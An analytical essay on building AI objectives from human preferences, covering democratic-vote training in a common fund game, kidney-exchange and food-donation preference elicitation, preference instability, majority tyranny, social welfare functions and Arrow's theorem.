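In the pilot sessions of Koster and colleagues, payout relative to endowment was the best predictor of votes. A player has the same endowment under both rules, so dividing by it can't change which rule gives her more. If a player with 4 coins receives 60 coins from the fund under one rule and 52 under the other, her relative payouts are 15 and 13, and the first rule is better for her on both measures. Dividing by endowment affects only how strongly a difference in coins should influence her vote compared with other players' votes, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that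 players judged a rule by how it treated them given what they started with.

Part of the result may come from the exchange rate. A coin was worth about 2.5 times as much in a group with 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins as in a group where everyone had 10, so an extra coin meant more money to a tail player with 2 coins than to one with 10. If the pilots used the same exchange rate, this alone could make relative payout a better predictor than plain coins in comparisons of tail players across groups. It would not explain a difference between head and tail players in the same group, because their coins were worth the same amount.

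Payouts also tend to be high when everyone contributes, so someone who votes for the rule that got the group to cooperate will often be voting for the rule that paid her more, even if she cares mainly about the group. The players cited personal gain when asked, but they were asked after voting. A test could better separate these motives by offering players two rules that pay them the same but treat the others differently, or by asking onlookers with no money at stake.

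Relative payout was therefore a reasonable basis for simulating votes in this game. The game provides much weaker evidence that people want a policy because it pays them more, or that the same formula would predict votes on a real tax.

### Choosing between patients

Other projects ask people directly about hard cases and build a rule from the answers. In a kidney exchange, patients swap donors when their own donors are willing but incompatible. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a kidney. Exchanges also give some patients priority, often using weights that a committee has chosen.

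In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried to get the weights from the public. They first asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to name four patient attributes that a policy should consider and four that it should not. The most popular attributes to consider were age, health problems linked to behaviour, and general health. The format affected the answers. The instructions used age as an example, and 80 people named it. Only nine said that a criminal record should count, but the researchers note that many more might have agreed if asked directly.

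Another 289 people then compared eight invented patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and were either healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Each person judged all 28 possible pairs. The researchers turned the 8,092 answers into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each comparison as a contest. If patients *i* and *j* have scores *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ, the probability that someone chooses *i* is:

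*P*(*i* over *j*) = *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ)

The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank had a score of 1, and an otherwise identical patient with skin cancer in remission had a score of 0.236. The model therefore predicts that about 81% of people would choose the healthy patient. The scores measure how reliably people choose one patient over another, so a slight preference that everyone shares would produce an enormous gap. A score about four times as high doesn't mean that people think saving the healthy patient is four times as important.

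Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties between solutions that gave kidneys to the same number of patients. They had never asked whether one favoured patient should outweigh two others. In simulations of five years of matching, the algorithm still matched about 62% of patients overall, but it matched those with the highest score nearly twice as often as those with the lowest. Almost all of the effect was on pairs with hard-to-match blood types. Replacing the scores with nearly equal ones in the same order made little difference, so the ranking mattered much more than the exact numbers.

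The researchers advise against using these weights in a real exchange. They say a real system would need more detailed attributes, expert advice, and input from patients, donors and hospital staff.

### Models that vote for their owners

Volunteers for the charity 412 Food Rescue carry surplus food from donors to organisations that need it, and someone must decide which organisation receives each donation. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues consulted 23 people directly involved in these donations for *WeBuildAI* (2019): three employees, six donors, eight recipients and six volunteers.

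For the *WeBuildAI* framework, participants said who should receive a donation in different cases, and each helped to build a computer model of their own views. For each donation, every model ranks the possible recipients. The rankings count as the participants' votes, and the Borda count combines them into a recommendation. A volunteer's model might rank the nearest recipients highest, while a recipient's might put those in the poorest neighbourhood first. Voting settles this trade-off between efficiency and equity case by case, so participants don't have to agree on a single set of weights.

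*WeBuildAI* reports that participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs. Such confidence affects whether people will accept the system, but people can also feel confident in a model that is wrong about their views in unusual cases. The researchers tried the approach with 412 Food Rescue, a working charity, which is closer to real use than a simulated kidney exchange. It is unclear whether the charity adopted the system for its daily deliveries.

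### Dilemmas for anyone online

*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) describes the project behind the driverless-car decisions that Rahwan and his coauthors collected. Visitors to a website saw a car that could not avoid harming someone and chose between outcomes, such as harm to passengers or harm to pedestrians. The researchers varied who those people were. Noothigattu and colleagues (2018) used data from 1.3 million people to model individual voters, then combined the models to predict which outcome the voters would choose in a new dilemma. This was a research demonstration, and no carmaker is known to use it.

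A million answers greatly reduce random error, but they don't correct for who chose to visit the site or for what the questions left out. Visitors knew exactly who would be harmed, while a real car has to work with probabilities. Their answers also had no consequences for them, whereas a player who votes for a bad rule in the common fund game may have to play under it again.

The three projects also traded familiarity with the problem for a larger number of participants. The food project had 23 people who knew the problem well, the kidney study had several hundred crowdworkers imagining a role they would never have, and the Moral Machine had a very large public answering about rare events. Adding voters helps only if they understand the choice well enough for their answers to be informative.

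### The same question on another day

Surveys of this kind usually ask each question once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether people would give the same answer again. Participants chose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, six of which appeared in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order.

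On pairs where nearly everyone agreed, individuals also gave the same answer about 99% of the time. On the pairs designed to divide people, individuals went against their own most common choice about 10% to 18% of the time. In the larger of the two studies, only 5 of 52 people never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

Careless clicking doesn't seem to explain this. Participants in the larger study had to confirm each choice, and they changed it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer on answers that went against their usual choice. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much priority each person gave to each patient, and found that people were less consistent when those estimates were nearly equal for the two patients.

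Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the test with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Average inconsistency ranged from 6% to 20%, depending on the pair. The measure cannot exceed 50%, because it counts how often people depart from their own most common answer. Someone who tossed a coin each time would score about 34% after six answers, or 38% after ten. On the hardest pairs, people were therefore more than half as inconsistent as they would have been if they had answered at random.

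The sample probably makes people look more consistent than they are. More than 1,200 people passed the attention checks, but about two thirds completed fewer than three sessions, and those who stayed may have been more careful than those who left. The questions were also hypothetical, and the participants were not doctors.

Boerstler and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found similar instability in dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, with 8% to 20% of participants changing their answers. Those dilemmas offer a choice between acting and doing nothing, which people may think about differently from a choice between two patients.

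### When inconsistent answers matter

Inconsistent individuals can still produce a reliable majority. Suppose 60% of people prefer option A, and everyone votes against their own preference 15% of the time. Option A then receives 57% of the votes, so it still wins, but by a smaller margin. Boerstler and colleagues measured individual consistency but did not test how much the group's overall choice would change.

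A vote can favour the less preferred option if one side is less certain than the other. Suppose 55% of people prefer A but vote for B by mistake 20% of the time, while the 45% who prefer B vote for A by mistake only 5% of the time. Option A receives about 46% of the votes and loses. A planner trained on these votes would favour B, even though most people prefer A when they are thinking clearly.

This is most likely to matter when two rules are close, as HCRM and the liberal egalitarian rule were in groups with unequal endowments. The kidney results may not carry over to that study, because its players had money at stake and voted on something they had just experienced. Asking them to vote again a week later would be an easy way to find out, but nobody has done it.

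People's answers can also change because they have changed their minds. In the 404-person study, Keswani and colleagues trained a simple model on each person's answers from each session. The predictions of a person's models agreed less as the time between sessions grew. A stronger model's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and models were both unstable than for people who were stable in both. Its error rate for the unstable group also rose over time in three of the four tests.

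Many of the more consistent people relied on fewer attributes in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case a designer should use their later answers. Or they may have grown tired and started taking shortcuts, in which case the earlier answers are better. Keswani and colleagues point out that the choices alone don't show which explanation is right.

### The same choice for different reasons

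Interviews can reveal reasons that choices don't show. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans in 2024 as they decided who should receive a kidney. In one comparison, a patient with a dependent would gain 10 years of life and a patient with no dependents would gain 20. Twelve people chose the patient with the dependent. One of them thought 10 years would let a parent see a child grow up. Another thought the advantages cancelled out, and so decided based on time on the waiting list.

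Suppose two people choose the same patient, one because the patient is a parent and the other because the patient has waited longer. A survey would record the same answer from both, but they would disagree about a parent who had just joined the list. Even people who considered the same attribute did so for different reasons. Some counted years on the waiting list because they showed how urgent the case was, some because the patient had suffered for longer, and others because they thought a queue should be fair.

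Half of the participants used cut-offs or similar adjustments. For example, one treated having any dependents as important but saw no difference between one child and two. Standard models often give each attribute a fixed weight and add up the results, so a second child would count as much as the first.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues have since used data on kidneys, food donations and trolley problems to compare ways of combining people's preferences (*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, 2026). They also assume that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of features, but note that designers can add features to capture more complicated views. A yes-or-no feature for having dependents would solve the problem in this example. But the designer has to know the feature is needed, and people in the interviews used different cut-offs.

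Four of the 20 participants changed an opinion during the interview. One had said the hours a patient could work should not matter, then began to use them as a sign of quality of life. Six lacked confidence in their judgements, and some said more information might change their decision. Explaining a choice can help people work out what they think, so the interview may partly create the preference it measures. A view someone has thought through may still be a better guide for policy than a quick first answer.

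### Reading about a rule or living under it

People can judge a rule from a description or from experience, and the two can lead to different choices. Koster and colleagues note that research has found such differences especially in risky decisions. They also say they don't know how players would have voted if someone had explained the rules.

A short trial of a rule can miss rare events. Suppose a rule has a 5% chance each round of taking everything a player earned in that round. About 60% of players would never see this happen in ten rounds, and they might vote for the rule without knowing about the danger. A written description would mention the danger, but might make some readers worry more than the odds justify.

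Experience also covers only the situations people happen to meet. A healthy worker can spend ten years under a sickness insurance scheme without learning whether it pays out properly. For policies like this, people who vote after experience are mostly judging the premiums. Designers could give people both a description and a trial, and treat the preference as more reliable if both lead to the same choice. However, Koster and colleagues warn that behaviour may depend on the wording of the description.

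### Preferences shaped by hardship or false beliefs

A preference can be stable, sincere and well measured and still be a poor guide to what would be good for the person who holds it. The simplest case is a preference based on a false belief. If a voter supports a tax because she wrongly thinks it will raise her income, following her vote leaves her worse off by her own standard. Correcting her belief before the vote respects her aims, provided the correction is accurate.

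Hardship is a more difficult case, because there may be no false belief to correct. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that people have adjusted to what they can get. Jon Elster compared this to the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Amartya Sen discussed a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Widows complained about their health far less than widowers did, although widows were a severely deprived group. A planner that sent help to those who said they needed it most would have neglected the widows.

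The same could happen with the food donations. An organisation that has always received very little may learn to ask for little, and a model trained on its stated preferences would keep its share small. Training a model on votes or choices can therefore preserve the conditions that shaped them.

The usual objection to overriding such preferences is that it is paternalistic, because it treats adults as unable to judge their own lives. The people doing the overriding are often richer and more powerful than those they claim to help, and circumstances have shaped their preferences too. A poor person who accepts a small improvement may want much more and have sensibly taken the best offer available, which an outsider could mistake for resignation.

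This objection is strong when a planner wants to replace people's votes with its own view of what is good for them. It is much weaker when the planner gives people information, lets them try alternatives or offers them more options, and then asks again. A society can also guarantee everyone some minimum, such as basic health care, without claiming to know what each person really wants. People who don't want the care can refuse it, and people who have learned to expect little are still offered it.

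Offering more options also addresses a limit of every vote between two rules. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* uses the assignment of students to schools to argue that collecting individual preferences may hinder social and distributive justice. A family can rank the schools on offer, but it can't use the ranking to say that all the local schools need more money. Likewise, players who voted for HCRM over the liberal egalitarian rule may have disliked both.

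### Choosing without knowing your place

Players in the 2022 study knew when they voted whether they had 10 coins or fewer than 10. In the earlier invented example, players who voted for more coins chose the levelling rule over the proportional rule by three to one. But suppose they vote before learning who will be richest, and each has an equal chance of every position. The proportional rule then gives them an average of 8.8 coins and the levelling rule about 8.1, so players who want the highest average would all choose the proportional rule. Players who care most about the worst outcome would still choose the levelling rule, which leaves the poorest players with 7 coins instead of 6.4.

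Rawls proposed this kind of choice, behind what he called a veil of ignorance, as a way to find fair principles for a society. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice*. In one version, people gathered wood in an online game, some from fields thick with trees and others from sparse ones. Participants chose the principle that would guide an AI assistant, which could either raise the total harvest by helping mainly in the rich fields or help the players who were worst off.

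Some participants knew which field they would have and others did not. Those who didn't know were more likely to choose to help the worst off and to give fairness as their reason. Differences in political views or willingness to take risks did not adequately explain the result. When participants later learned their position, those who had chosen without knowing it were more likely to keep their choice, even if changing it would have benefited them.

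These results suggest that hiding people's positions from them brings out a view of fairness that self-interest can otherwise mask, but they don't show that this is the right view to train AI on. People behind a veil have to imagine lives they haven't lived, so they lose the main advantage of voting after experience. For example, someone who has always been healthy may badly misjudge what a disabled person needs.

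Designers could combine the two methods in a game. Under each rule, each player could play several rounds as the head player and several as a tail player. Players would then vote before chance decides their role in the final rounds. Comparing these votes with votes from players who knew their role would show how much of a rule's popularity depends on personal advantage.

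## Does a majority target wrong the minority?

Players who know their role can vote for whatever favours it, and in the 2022 game three of the four players shared the same role. The fourth could lose every time. Political theorists call this danger the tyranny of the majority, and Koster and colleagues accept that a system trained on votes may inherit it. The objection to such a system has three premises:

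1. A vote counts the same however much the voter stands to gain or lose.
2. The same people can be on the losing side every time.
3. A system that searches through millions of simulated games for votes will find rules that take advantage of both facts.

A rule that gives three players one more coin each and takes 10 from the fourth can win by three votes to one. Under the 2022 voting formula, a change in payoff hardly affects a vote that is nearly certain, so a designer loses little support by taking more from someone who already opposes the rule. If a head player has only a 2% chance of voting for it, taking another 10 coins from her lowers the expected vote count by 0.015, while giving them to an undecided tail player with 4 coins raises it by 0.47.

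How often each person loses depends on whether the same people are in the minority each time. If ten separate decisions each pass by 70% to 30%, the losses can be spread so that everyone gets their way in seven of them, or the same 30% can lose all ten with identical vote counts. In politics, a group that keeps losing can organise, bargain and try to persuade others. Sætra and colleagues stress that such groups help many parts of the electorate to be heard. Training on votes has no equivalent to this organising, bargaining and persuasion.

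The designer network treats the four positions alike, but its inputs include each player's endowment, so it could treat whoever had 10 coins differently from the rest. Laws can likewise burden a group without naming it.

Even if all three premises hold, a person can lose a vote without being wronged. The head player received 10 coins by chance, and many people would say she has no strong claim to keep the whole advantage. The objection is more serious when people lose far more than others gain, lose repeatedly, or lose something that nobody should put to a vote.

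### When the minority is rich

Koster and colleagues reply that the problem is less serious in their game. They chose endowments that resemble real income distributions, in which the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged, so a rule that favours the majority also favours the disadvantaged.

This is true of the endowments tested, but in those groups the tail players all had the same amount, so nobody was poorer than the majority. Real societies have a poorest tenth as well as a richest tenth. With endowments of 10, 8, 8 and 2, three well-off players would outnumber one poor player. The voting formula might give her some protection, because one extra coin would raise an undecided player's chance of voting for the rule by about 17 percentage points if her endowment were 2 coins, but by only 4 if it were 8. But that protection comes from dividing payouts by endowments, and a majority vote doesn't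 guarantee it.

The head player also had two protections unrelated to voting. The planner could not touch coins that she kept, so she could always finish a round with 10. The others also needed her money, because with endowments of 10, 2, 2 and 2, she held 62.5% of all the coins. Results under the rational mechanism showed that everyone suffered if she stopped contributing. By contrast, a small religious group or people with a rare disability may have nothing that the majority needs, and no way to opt out.

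It would help to know whether head players themselves liked HCRM. Koster and colleagues chart head and tail players' votes separately, but report counts and significance tests only for the two combined. In groups with unequal endowments, HCRM won 371 of 608 votes against the libertarian rule, according to their preprint. Those groups had 152 head players and 456 tail players, so all 371 votes could have come from tail players.

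Head players had a financial reason to oppose HCRM. If three tail players with 4 coins each contribute everything, a head player can finish a round with 16 coins under the libertarian rule, but with no more than 10 under the liberal egalitarian rule, which HCRM broadly resembles. Since votes mostly followed self-interest, many head players probably voted for the libertarian rule, though some may have cared about the other players.

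Koster and colleagues limit their reply to this game. They write in the preprint that the general problem has no straightforward solution.

### Vote share and winner-takes-all

"Majority preference" only loosely describes the system's target, because training maximised expected votes and the real vote only set each rule's chance of being used again. A head player who disagreed with the other three therefore still had a 25% chance of getting the rule she voted for, whereas a winner-takes-all vote would have given her none.

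This kind of lottery is a random dictatorship, because it is equivalent to picking one voter at random and doing what that voter wants. Over many decisions, a permanent minority of 30% would get its way about 30% of the time. But the lottery sometimes imposes a rule that most people dislike, and few societies would let chance decide their tax system.

The lottery decided only which rule the players would see again. It didn't make HCRM itself a compromise, because training could still produce a rule that lost one voter's support if it won more votes from others. Still, a designer has more reason to seek broad support when maximising votes than when maximising the chance of a majority. The table compares two invented rules, assuming that players vote independently and a coin toss settles ties.

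| | Chance that each player votes for it | Expected votes | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad rule | 62%, 62%, 62%, 62% | 2.48 | 67.7% |
| Narrow rule | 80%, 80%, 80%, 0% | 2.40 | 70.4% |

A designer who wants as many votes as possible would choose the broad rule, while one who only wants to win would choose the narrow rule and give up the fourth player's vote. In a large electorate, the second designer has no reason to seek support beyond a safe majority.

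Other ways of voting can give minorities more influence. US courts have recommended cumulative voting, in which each voter has as many votes as there are open positions and can put several on one candidate. Suppose 100 people elect five representatives, and 30 of them form a minority. If voters can give each candidate only one vote, the other 70 can win every seat. Under cumulative voting, the minority can put all 150 of its votes on one candidate. The majority has 350 votes, too few to give five candidates 150 each, so the minority is sure of a seat. *Cumulative Voting Increases Minority Turnout and Representation* (Casella, Guo and Jiang, 2021) reports a laboratory election in which voting was costly. The results supported the prediction that cumulative voting would lead minority voters to turn out more, relative to the majority, and win a larger share of the seats.

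This method also lets people show what matters most to them, because a vote used on one candidate can't be used on another. But it needs several positions or decisions, because voters making a single choice between two redistribution rules can't give up influence on one decision to gain more on another.

### Four standards for the same policies

A planner can use a social welfare function instead of counting votes. This formula combines each person's welfare into a single score for the group. Suppose four people each start with a welfare of 5, and the planner is considering two policies.

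| | Starting point | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare of each person | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 6, 6, 6, 1 | 9, 9, 9, 3 |
| Votes for the change | | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Sum | 20 | 19 | 30 |
| Product | 625 | 216 | 2,187 |
| Lowest | 5 | 1 | 3 |

A majority would accept either policy by the same margin, even though under policy A the fourth person loses 4 so that the others can gain 1 each.

A utilitarian planner maximises the sum, and so rejects A and accepts B, where the others' total gain of 12 outweighs the fourth person's loss of 2.

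Maximising the product, known as Nash welfare after the mathematician John Nash, leads to the same choices here but gives more weight to people who have little. Doubling one person's welfare, whether from 1 to 2 or from 5 to 10, doubles the product. If policy B left the fourth person with 0.5 instead of 3, it would still have the higher sum (27.5 against 20) but the lower product (364.5 against 625).

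A maximin planner looks only at the worst-off person and rejects both policies, because each leaves someone with less than 5.

A planner can also treat rights as fixed constraints, ruling some policies out before comparing the rest. A rule that nobody's welfare may fall below 3 would exclude policy A but allow policy B, while a minimum of 4 would exclude both. A floor on welfare captures only part of what people mean by rights, which also cover how a government treats people. Banning a minority's religion would violate its members' rights even if the government paid them generous compensation.

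Koster and colleagues suggest in the preprint that designers could add constraints of this kind to the voting target, though they don't argue for or against doing so. They distinguish hard constraints, which forbid an outcome, from soft ones, which subtract a penalty from the score. An optimiser will break a soft constraint whenever doing so wins more votes than the penalty subtracts. For example, if the penalty for pushing someone below the floor is half a vote and doing so gains a whole vote, the constraint won't protect that person.

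### What each standard costs

Maximising the sum of people's welfare can justify very heavy losses for a few people if enough others gain. The best-known defence of this approach is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that a group chooses between risky prospects as consistently as economists expect a rational individual to, and that the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are. Harsanyi proved that such a group must maximise a weighted sum of its members' welfare. However, the theorem doesn't determine the weights, and critics can reject its premises, for example because they think a group should care how evenly it spreads a risk.

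Maximin has the opposite problem. It would reject a policy that gave the four people 9, 9, 9 and 4.9, because the fourth person would lose a tenth of a point. Nash welfare avoids both extremes, but its result depends on what counts as zero. Nash studied bargaining and measured each person's gain relative to what they would have without an agreement. If the starting point of 5 counts as zero, the fourth person's gain is negative under both policies, so she would agree to neither.

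Someone has to choose which rights people have, and those rights can protect the wrong people. In the 2022 game, the planner couldn't take coins that players kept, which amounted to a property right. This protected the head player, who had the most to lose, and limited how much any redistribution rule could help the others.

Social welfare functions also require comparing welfare between people, and there is no agreed way to do this. Suppose we had measured the fourth person's welfare on the wrong scale, and all her numbers should be ten times as large. She then starts at 50, and has 10 under policy A and 30 under policy B. The sum is now 65 at the start and 57 under policy B, so the utilitarian planner should reject B. The worst-off person is now one of the other three, who gain from both policies, so the maximin planner should accept both. Only the verdicts based on the product stay the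 same, because multiplying one person's numbers by ten multiplies every product by ten.

Asking people how strongly they feel gives them a reason to exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a version of this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of training a language model on people's comparisons of its answers. In their model, people's choices are partly random but become more consistent the more strongly they feel. Anyone can gain by answering as if they felt more strongly than they do, and exaggerating further always helps a little more.

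A vote between two options avoids both problems, since it needs no common scale and voters gain nothing by exaggerating. This is a good reason to reserve votes for choices where people's stakes are roughly similar, and to use constraints to prevent the worst losses.

### Averaging people's preferences

Designers sometimes hope to be fair to everyone by averaging their preferences. Noothigattu and colleagues did this with the Moral Machine data by describing each voter's preferences as weights on features of the dilemma, such as the number of people in danger, and averaging the weights.

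In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) analysed the effect of averaging preferences across two groups when everyone within each group agrees. They found that the minority wins a smaller share of the disputed cases than its share of the population, even if everyone reports their preferences honestly, and that the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more.

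For example, suppose 75% of people care only about feature 1 and 25% care only about feature 2. The average weights are then 0.75 and 0.25. In a disputed case, one option is better on feature 1 and the other on feature 2. With these weights, the minority's option wins only if its advantage on feature 2 is more than three times the other option's advantage on feature 1. If the two advantages are independent and equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the minority wins one in six disputed cases (about 17%), although it is 25% of the population.

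The majority could make this worse by pretending to dislike feature 2 and reporting a weight of −1/3 on it instead of zero. The average weight on feature 2 would then be 0.75 × (−1/3) + 0.25 × 1 = 0, and the minority would lose every disputed case. The minority could respond with its own false report, and the two sides might keep changing their reports indefinitely. Feffer and colleagues found that when the reports do stabilize, the majority always wins.

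Winning fewer cases can be fair, because some cases matter more than others. In the example, the minority wins the cases where its option has the largest relative advantage. If the weights correctly measure what people gain, averaging them maximises total welfare. The result therefore shows a conflict between maximising welfare and giving each group a proportional share of decisions.

### Comparing objectives on real choices

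Wojtowicz and colleagues (2026) have since compared several objectives using people's actual choices. For each choice between two options, let *d* be how much more a person values the first option than the second, and let *p* be the probability that the AI system picks the first. The person's welfare is the average of *d* × (*p* − ½) over all the choices. A system that tosses a coin gives everyone a welfare of zero, so a person with negative welfare would have been better off with a coin toss.

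Policy A, for example, is worth 1 to each of three people and −4 to the fourth, compared with staying at the starting point.

| Objective | Chance of choosing A | Welfare of each of the three | Welfare of the fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 100% | 0.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Random dictatorship | 75% | 0.25 | −1 | −0.25 |
| Nobody does worse than a coin toss | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest total | 0% | −0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

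When there is only one decision and people disagree about it, the only way to protect everyone is to toss a coin. Protecting everyone requires less sacrifice when there are more decisions. Suppose the system must also decide separately on policy B, which is worth 4 to each of the three and −2 to the fourth. If it rejects A and accepts B, the three have an average welfare of 0.75 and the fourth has 0.5, so everyone does better than with a coin toss.

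The study's mathematical contribution is to make it easy to guarantee everyone a minimum level of welfare. When preferences are weighted sums of features, one list of numbers summarises everything about the system's behaviour that affects people's welfare. Each person's welfare is a weighted sum of those numbers, so a computer can find the highest total welfare that keeps everyone at or above the minimum. The solution is the same as if the planner had given extra weight to exactly the people who would otherwise fall below it.

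The researchers also allow for public spirit, the willingness to accept some personal loss if others gain enough. A number *γ* between 0 and 1 measures how public-spirited people are. A person accepts a policy if (1 − *γ*) times their loss is no more than *γ* times the group's average gain. Under policy B, the fourth person loses 2 and the average gain is 2.5, so she would accept it if *γ* is at least about 0.44. She would never accept policy A, because it lowers the group's average.

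Besides the kidney, food donation and trolley data, Wojtowicz and colleagues used 2,387 people's comparisons of language model answers. In the language model data, some people were worse off than with a coin toss, whether the system maximised total welfare, used RLHF or copied a random dictatorship. Setting a minimum for each person prevented this but lowered average welfare, and stricter minimums lowered it further. Most of the loss came from protecting a small number of people. Removing one of them from the data would have made everyone else better off.

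The random dictatorship spread welfare more evenly than the highest-total and RLHF systems when people's choices were consistent. Its total welfare was below the highest possible total by 15.7% in the kidney data, 26.0% for language model answers, 31.0% for food donations and 41.8% for trolley problems. The loss was smaller where people agreed more. In theory the loss has no limit, because a small group may care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose, but none of the four datasets had that pattern.

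These results depend on estimates of how strongly people feel, which the researchers inferred from how consistently each person chose. By this measure, a person who agonises over which patient should receive a kidney, and sometimes changes her mind, would seem to care less than someone who applies a simple rule without much thought. The estimates are also rough for some individuals, which makes a guaranteed minimum less reliable for them. In tests on choices the researchers had held back, the models correctly predicted 87.8% of choices about kidneys but only 60.1% of choices about trolley problems, where guessing would be right half the time.

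The study includes maximin in its theory but tests neither maximin nor Nash welfare on the data. It also leaves open who should set the weights and minimums. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that ordinary RLHF already involves such choices, since whoever recruits the people who compare answers decides whose preferences count.

### Who is counted

Every objective in this section can protect only the people it includes. Guaranteeing a minimum for each of the 2,387 people in the language model data doesn't protect anyone else. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that if participants are a random sample of the population, the expected welfare loss from using a sample has an upper bound inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so four times as many people would halve the bound. A larger sample doesn't correct biased recruitment. If a group makes up 10% of the public but 2% of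 participants, it will have a fifth of the influence it should have, however many people take part.

A policy can affect people who have no vote on it. Suppose the common fund pays for a factory, and each coin contributed causes 0.7 coins of damage to neighbours downstream. If players with 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins all contribute everything, they gain 13.2 coins in total and the neighbours lose 15.4. The players could still vote unanimously for a rule that encourages full contributions. Giving the neighbours a vote would help, but someone must first decide who counts as affected. It may be simpler to make the fund pay for the damage and let the players choose any rule that is still worthwhile after compensation.

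People who don't exist yet can't vote. In the 2025 pool game, players with a full pool of 200 units can keep about 57 a round and return enough to refill it. If each group played ten rounds and then handed the pool to the next, a group could keep all 200 units in its last round, about 143 more than if it refilled the pool. The next group alone would lose about 570 units over its ten rounds. If the current players care only about their own earnings, they will vote for a rule that lets them empty the pool.

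A planner could add the welfare of later groups to its objective. But if it counts all of them equally and the game may go on for a very long time, the current players become a tiny minority, and the planner could require almost any sacrifice from them. A fixed requirement to hand on a full pool avoids this. Each group gives up 143 units once, and nobody has to guess how future players would vote, as long as they will want something in the pool.

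## Is there a consistent majority preference to aim at?

Even if everyone affected by a policy has a vote, there may be no option that a majority prefers to every other. Suppose three players must share 12 coins, and each votes for whichever division gives them more.

| Division | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 8 |

Players 2 and 3 prefer B to A, players 1 and 3 prefer C to B, and players 1 and 2 prefer A to C. Each player ranks the divisions consistently, but the majority preferences form a loop, which voting theorists call a Condorcet cycle.

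Adding more options doesn't guarantee that one of them will win every majority vote. Suppose three players divide 12 coins by majority vote. An equal split of 4 coins each loses to a split of 6, 6 and 0. Every division gives at least one player some coins, and the other two can always vote to take those coins and share them. With four players, the other three can do the same and win by three votes to one. When three or more people who care only about their own money divide a fixed sum this way, every division therefore loses to some other division.

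A system trained to win votes would have no fixed target here. If it had to choose among these three divisions, it would learn to propose A against C, B against A, and C against B. It would appear to succeed, because each proposal would win two thirds of the votes.

### Why the 2022 tournament had a winner

The simulated tournament that Koster and colleagues ran before training HCRM produced no such cycle. In the published results, the liberal egalitarian rule beat each of its eight rivals, which makes it a Condorcet winner.

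One reason is that no rule in the family can pay one tail player more than another if both have the same endowment and contribute the same amount. If all three tail players behave alike, they receive the same payouts and rank the rules in the same order. Their three votes then decide every contest, and because they share one consistent ranking, there can be no cycle. The virtual players' contributions were partly random, so tail players did sometimes receive different amounts, but the rules could not set them against each other as divisions A, B and C do.

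Players in the 2022 game also changed how much they contributed in response to the rule, whereas the three players above always have 12 coins to share. A rule that took too much from the head player shrank the fund, which is how the rational mechanism lost votes. This makes it harder to win votes by taking one player's money and sharing it among the rest, but cycles are still possible.

The liberal egalitarian rule was the best only within a small family of rules, and HCRM, which is outside that family, later beat it in the overall vote. Even within the family, the liberal egalitarian rule led the runner-up by so little that a slightly different model of how people vote might have produced another winner.

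### Winning against chosen rivals

HCRM's victories have the same limit, because an untested rule might beat it. In their preprint, Koster and colleagues describe choosing the rival rules as one way for people to keep control over the system. This choice also gives whoever makes it some control over which rule appears most popular.

The votes of real players don't rule out a cycle in majority preferences. With endowments of 10, 2, 2 and 2, the liberal egalitarian rule won 56.5% of the votes against HCRM, and HCRM won 55.4% against the rational mechanism. If most players also preferred the rational mechanism to the liberal egalitarian rule, the three would form a cycle, but players never voted on that pair. They voted on only four of the ten possible pairings among HCRM and its four rival rules.

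Testing all ten would be expensive but informative. The elections between versions of HCMD-zero were a partial substitute, but the voters were simulated and the only candidates were rules the system had produced.

### Two theorems and their conditions

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty goes beyond majority voting. He considered methods that turn the rankings of a finite number of people into one ranking for the group, when there are at least three options. He asked for four things:

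- The method works for every possible combination of individual rankings, and always gives a complete and consistent group ranking. If the group ranks A above B and B above C, it also ranks A above C.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A against B, and not on what anyone thinks of C.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always become the group's.

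Arrow proved that no method meets all four conditions. Majority voting on each pair fails to give a consistent ranking when majority preferences form a cycle. The Borda count always gives a consistent ranking, but its order of A and B can depend on where voters rank C.

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 published proofs of a related theorem about honest voting. It covers methods that pick a single winner without using chance, where voters may submit any ranking and at least three options can win. If no voter can gain by submitting a false ranking, whatever the others submit, then the method is a dictatorship, meaning that the winner is always one particular voter's favourite among the options that can win.

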